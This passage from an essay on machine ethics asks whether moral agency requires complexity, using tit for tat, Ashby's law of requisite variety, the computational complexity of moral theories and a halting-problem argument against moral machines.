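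Complexity may be worth protecting, but that does not mean it must exist before anything can be right or wrong. Even a very simple machine could destroy something complex, for example by burning down a library. If complexity is only one of several valuable things, a simple creature's pain can be bad for reasons unrelated to complexity. Ethics would depend on complexity only if nothing else had value. That is hard to believe, because burning a hand on a stove is bad for a person even though she remains as complex as she was before.

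Measuring value by depth also gives odd results for copies. Bennett judged a bottle of bacteria only slightly more complex than a single bacterium. By the same reasoning, if a person had a perfect duplicate, killing either one would remove almost no depth from the world, but it would still be murder. So even if organised complexity has some value, it can't be all that matters about a person.

### Cooperation between two-state machines

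To see whether simple beings could treat each other well, let there be two creatures, each with parasites on its back that only the other can reach. Whenever they meet, each either grooms the other or doesn't. Grooming takes effort, so the payoffs to one creature are as follows:

| | The other grooms | The other doesn't groom |
|---|---|---|
| It grooms | 3 | 0 |
| It doesn't groom | 5 | 1 |

Two creatures deciding whether to groom each other face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each gets more by not grooming, but both get more if both groom than if neither does. In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen use the dilemma to show how the best choice for a part can be bad for the whole. They suggest that we could define the task of ethics as finding rules and controls that reconcile what is best for the part with what is best for the whole.

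One such rule is tit for tat, which won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. A creature that follows it grooms at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the other did last time. A machine needs only two states for this:

| State | What it does | Next state if the other grooms | Next state if the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Grooms | 1 | 2 |
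| 2 | Doesn't groom | 1 | 2 |

Over ten meetings, two creatures that play tit for tat get 30 points each, and two that never groom get 10 each. If a tit-for-tat creature meets one that never grooms, it gets 0 the first time and 1 the other nine times, or 9 in all, while the other gets 5 + 9 = 14. Tit for tat therefore never beats its partner, but it does well among its own kind. Suppose a proportion p of a large population plays tit for tat, the rest never groom, and creatures pair up at random for ten meetings. The average scores are then

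tit for tat: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p
never groom: 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

Tit for tat does better as soon as 17p is greater than 1, which takes just under 6% of the population.

More structure can even make cooperation harder. A creature that knew there would be exactly ten meetings could groom nine times and then stop, which would earn it 32 points against tit for tat instead of 30. A clever partner would expect this and stop at the ninth meeting, so the first creature would do better to stop at the eighth, and so on. Perfectly rational creatures who knew all this about each other would never groom. Mutual cooperation can still be stable if the players are machines with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds, a result that Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 and Stenseke (2024) reports in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. A machine with two states can't count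 to ten, so it can't cooperate nine times and then defect.

### Is tit for tat ethics?

If the creatures feel the parasites, grooming benefits them. Two states are then enough for conduct that leaves everyone better off, and each creature is a source of good in Floridi and Sanders's sense. If the players are machines that feel nothing, nobody benefits, because the payoffs are only numbers.

But agents can cooperate and still act wrongly. Suppose two petrol stations on a lonely road each start with a high price, keep it high as long as the other does, and cut it if the other cuts. They are playing tit for tat, and their cooperation makes every driver pay too much. Seeing what is wrong with this requires thinking about people outside the game, and nothing in a two-state machine represents them.

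Tit for tat also treats an accident like a refusal. If one creature accidentally misses a turn, the other skips the next one in response, and from then on they take turns grooming. Each gets 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A rule that overlooks a missed turn one time in three, at random, would soon get them grooming each other again, and the machine would need only a die to follow it. But the machine would overlook a deliberate refusal as often as a slip, so the rule only resembles forgiveness. A person who forgives a friend for being late does so for a reason, such as that his train broke down.

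Two-state machines can have a little ethics if ethics is whatever reconciles the interests of individuals with those of the group, but none if it requires someone to act for a moral reason. Under the second definition, we still have to ask what a moral agent needs.

### Eight situations and two responses

Tit for tat works because the creatures' world is so simple. Vidal and Heylighen think that fixed moral rules might work reasonably well in a very stable world with few interactions, but not in ours. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in animals and machines, had already found a way to quantify this kind of problem, which he called the law of requisite variety and explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

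Suppose a carer looks after a patient who can have eight kinds of crisis, and the carer has only two possible responses. Suppose also that the same response always leads to different outcomes in different kinds of crisis. However cleverly the carer chooses, she must use one of the responses for at least four of the crises, so there will be at least four kinds of outcome. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of situations ÷ number of responses.

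Here, that is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. For every crisis to end the same way, with the patient safe, she needs eight responses.

The law is only a matter of counting, so it holds wherever its assumption does, but in ethics the assumption often fails. If one of the carer's two responses is to call an ambulance, that may save the patient in six of the eight crises. Many duties are duties not to do something, and a person can respect other people's property in a thousand different situations by leaving it alone.

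Even where the law applies, it requires little structure for choosing a response, since three two-way switches can select any of eight responses. As with Himma's moral rules, most of the structure would probably be needed to tell the situations apart, an ability the law assumes.

### When options combine

Ashby's law concerns how many responses an agent has, but not how hard it is to choose between them. Stenseke studies that difficulty using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

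Suppose a town is flooding and a coordinator can take n different measures, such as opening the school as a shelter or closing the bridge. He can't judge each measure separately, because closing the bridge may cut off the school. If he can use any combination of measures, he has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to compare, leaving out the option of doing nothing. Four measures give 15 combinations and thirty give 1,073,741,823. If he took a second to judge each combination, thirty measures would take him 34 years. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about a second for thirty measures, but about 37 years for sixty and 40 trillion years for a hundred. If the order also matters, even four measures give 64 possible plans.

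An agent who knows nothing about how the measures interact can't skip any combination, since the one skipped might be the best. Usually the agent knows something about how they interact and can rule out many combinations at once.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

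For many problems, nobody has found a tractable method or proved that there isn't one. For example, two sisters who inherit forty objects may want to divide them into two shares of exactly equal value. They can check a proposed division by adding up the values, but to find an equal one they may have to try a huge number of divisions. Yes-or-no problems for which a quick check can confirm the answer "yes" form a class called NP. The sisters' problem is NP-hard, which means that a tractable method for solving it would give us tractable methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have tractable methods.

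"NP-hard" describes the worst case. If each of the sisters' objects is worth a whole number of pounds, and none is worth more than a few hundred, a standard method will divide them quickly.

### Three moral theories as problems for a computer

Stenseke asks how hard it would be for a computer to do exactly what each of three kinds of moral theory requires. One of these, consequentialism, judges actions by their outcomes. Stenseke first supposes that the computer can consult an "oracle" that reveals the outcome of any action. If there are n possible actions, the computer can then find the best single action in about n steps, but finding the best combination of actions takes exponentially many.

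Without the oracle, the computer also has to predict outcomes. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. Finding the best plan for an unlimited future in a world the computer can only partly observe is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case.

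Deontology judges actions by whether they conform to duties or rules. A computer that stores the right response to every situation can follow the rules in a single step, but someone must already have worked out all the responses, as the programmers of Block's lookup table did for conversations. Stenseke also considers a version of the Golden Rule in which an agent checks each possible action against everyone else's preferences. With ten actions and five other people who have twenty preferences each, that takes 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 checks. This is tractable, but the agent has to know everyone's preferences perfectly.

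The problem becomes harder if the rules must also be the ones that benefit everyone most. Stenseke treats this as a search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

Virtue ethics focuses on a person's character. Stenseke thinks analysing all of it would require a computational description of a human being, so he considers only the ability to learn from experience. He uses weather forecasting to explain why no method of learning works in every possible world. If each of three days is either sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences. Whatever method a forecaster uses, she will get all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences and no days right in one sequence. Averaged over all eight sequences,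 she does no better than someone tossing a coin. To do better, she has to assume that some sequences are more likely than others. Similarly, someone learning courage from examples has to make assumptions about which features of the examples matter.

Stenseke concludes from these and many similar results that perfect moral machines are impossible. He assumes that P ≠ NP and uses the standard mathematical model of a computer. The conclusion is plausible, but a "perfect" machine would have to find the best answer to every problem of these kinds in a reasonable time, a standard that no human meets either.

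Earlier studies differ on how complex the theories are relative to one another. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found hedonism less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which he placed in equivalent classes. Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022) that Felix Lindner and colleagues later found a large difference between deontology and utilitarianism. Their test for whether a plan breaks a deontological rule takes time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas the utilitarian test belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Reynolds analysed the evaluation of actions and Lindner and colleagues analysed the evaluation of plans. How hard a moral theory is to follow depends a good deal on how one formulates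 it as a computational problem.

### What morality can ask of a limited agent

Stenseke also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that tractability limits moral behaviour, moral thinking and the solving of moral problems. He offers it partly as a hypothesis about human psychology and partly as a standard for moral theories. A theory meant to guide someone's actions should not require more computation than that person can manage.

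He thinks the thesis could also help us decide when to blame people. If the coordinator has an hour to choose from thirty measures and misses the best combination, we shouldn't blame him for not considering a billion alternatives, though we might blame him if he never looked at a map.

If this is right, the difficulty of moral problems is a poor reason to think that ethics requires complex beings. An agent's duties are less demanding when it has less time, memory or knowledge. A simple agent would therefore have easier duties than ours, rather than failing at the same ones. A thermostat, however, has no duties at all, because it can't act for moral reasons.

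### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, appeals to a different limit on computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

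Passamonti uses this to argue that machines that learn their moral principles from examples can't be moral agents:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every circumstance, and in time.
2. Because of the halting problem, we can't be certain that such a machine will always do this.
3. Therefore, such a machine is not a moral agent.

Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. Just before it strikes, civilians gather near the target. The drone has to weigh its mission against its commitments to limit civilian harm and obey international law. If its calculation never ends, it will strike the base without having decided to. Passamonti says that Turing's result rules out a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that could find out beforehand whether the drone will reach a decision.

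Turing's result rules out a checker that works for every program, but we can still prove that a particular program will stop. A program that goes through the coordinator's combinations once, for example, will stop when it gets to the last one. Passamonti would answer that we can't understand principles that a machine has learned from examples, but we don't need to understand why a program gives its answers to know that it will stop. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of calculations and then produce an output, whatever they have learned. Engineers could also give the drone a timer that calls off the strike if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds.

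The first premise is also too strict. Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze in emergencies. A lifeguard who freezes while someone is drowning is still a moral agent, and we may even blame him. We also can't be certain that other people will reach a decision every time, but we still consider them moral agents.

The halting problem has little to do with how complex an agent is. A program with a million lines may always stop, and the four-line program with a "second-order desire" could run forever if we limited the strength of one of its desires.

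### Hard problems and simple agents

The same is true of the problems that Stenseke studies. A very short program could find the coordinator's best combination by listing the combinations, scoring each one, and keeping the best so far. For a hundred measures, it would need 100 bits to store the current combination, another 100 for the best one, and a little more for the scores. If someone supplied a simple formula for the scores, the program would find the perfect answer, but it would take trillions of years, and the town would flood long before then. A hard problem may require a very long computation, but whoever solves it need not be complex.

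A better argument for complexity is that moral agents have deadlines. The short program is far too slow, and a lookup table with an answer for every possible flood would be fast but impossibly large. To choose well within an hour, the coordinator needs something between the two, such as knowledge of the town and good ways of ruling out bad plans, and that takes structure. How much structure depends on how varied the problems are, how little time there is, and how good the answer has to be.

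Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much time simple rules can save. They simulated ten situations, each offering several actions with values between −40 and 40, and had three programs make 300 decisions. The first program tried every action, then compared all the results each time before choosing the best. The second chose any action that had produced a positive value, so it was faster but did less good. The third tried everything once and then stored the best action as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first program in a twentieth of the time.

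The programs had an easy task, because the experimenters had already put a value on every action. They also had to try the worst actions to find out that they were bad, which would be a dangerous way to learn which medicines are poisonous. But an agent can learn some rules from others who already know the danger, as children learn from adults not to play with matches.

An agent that follows simple rules will often do less good than it could. If the coordinator always evacuates the lowest streets first, he will sometimes make a mistake that a better planner would have avoided. He is still a moral agent, because he follows the rule in order to keep people from drowning and can explain this. The program that searches every combination might save more people, but like the device that chose medicines by drawing beads, it would not do so for a moral reason.
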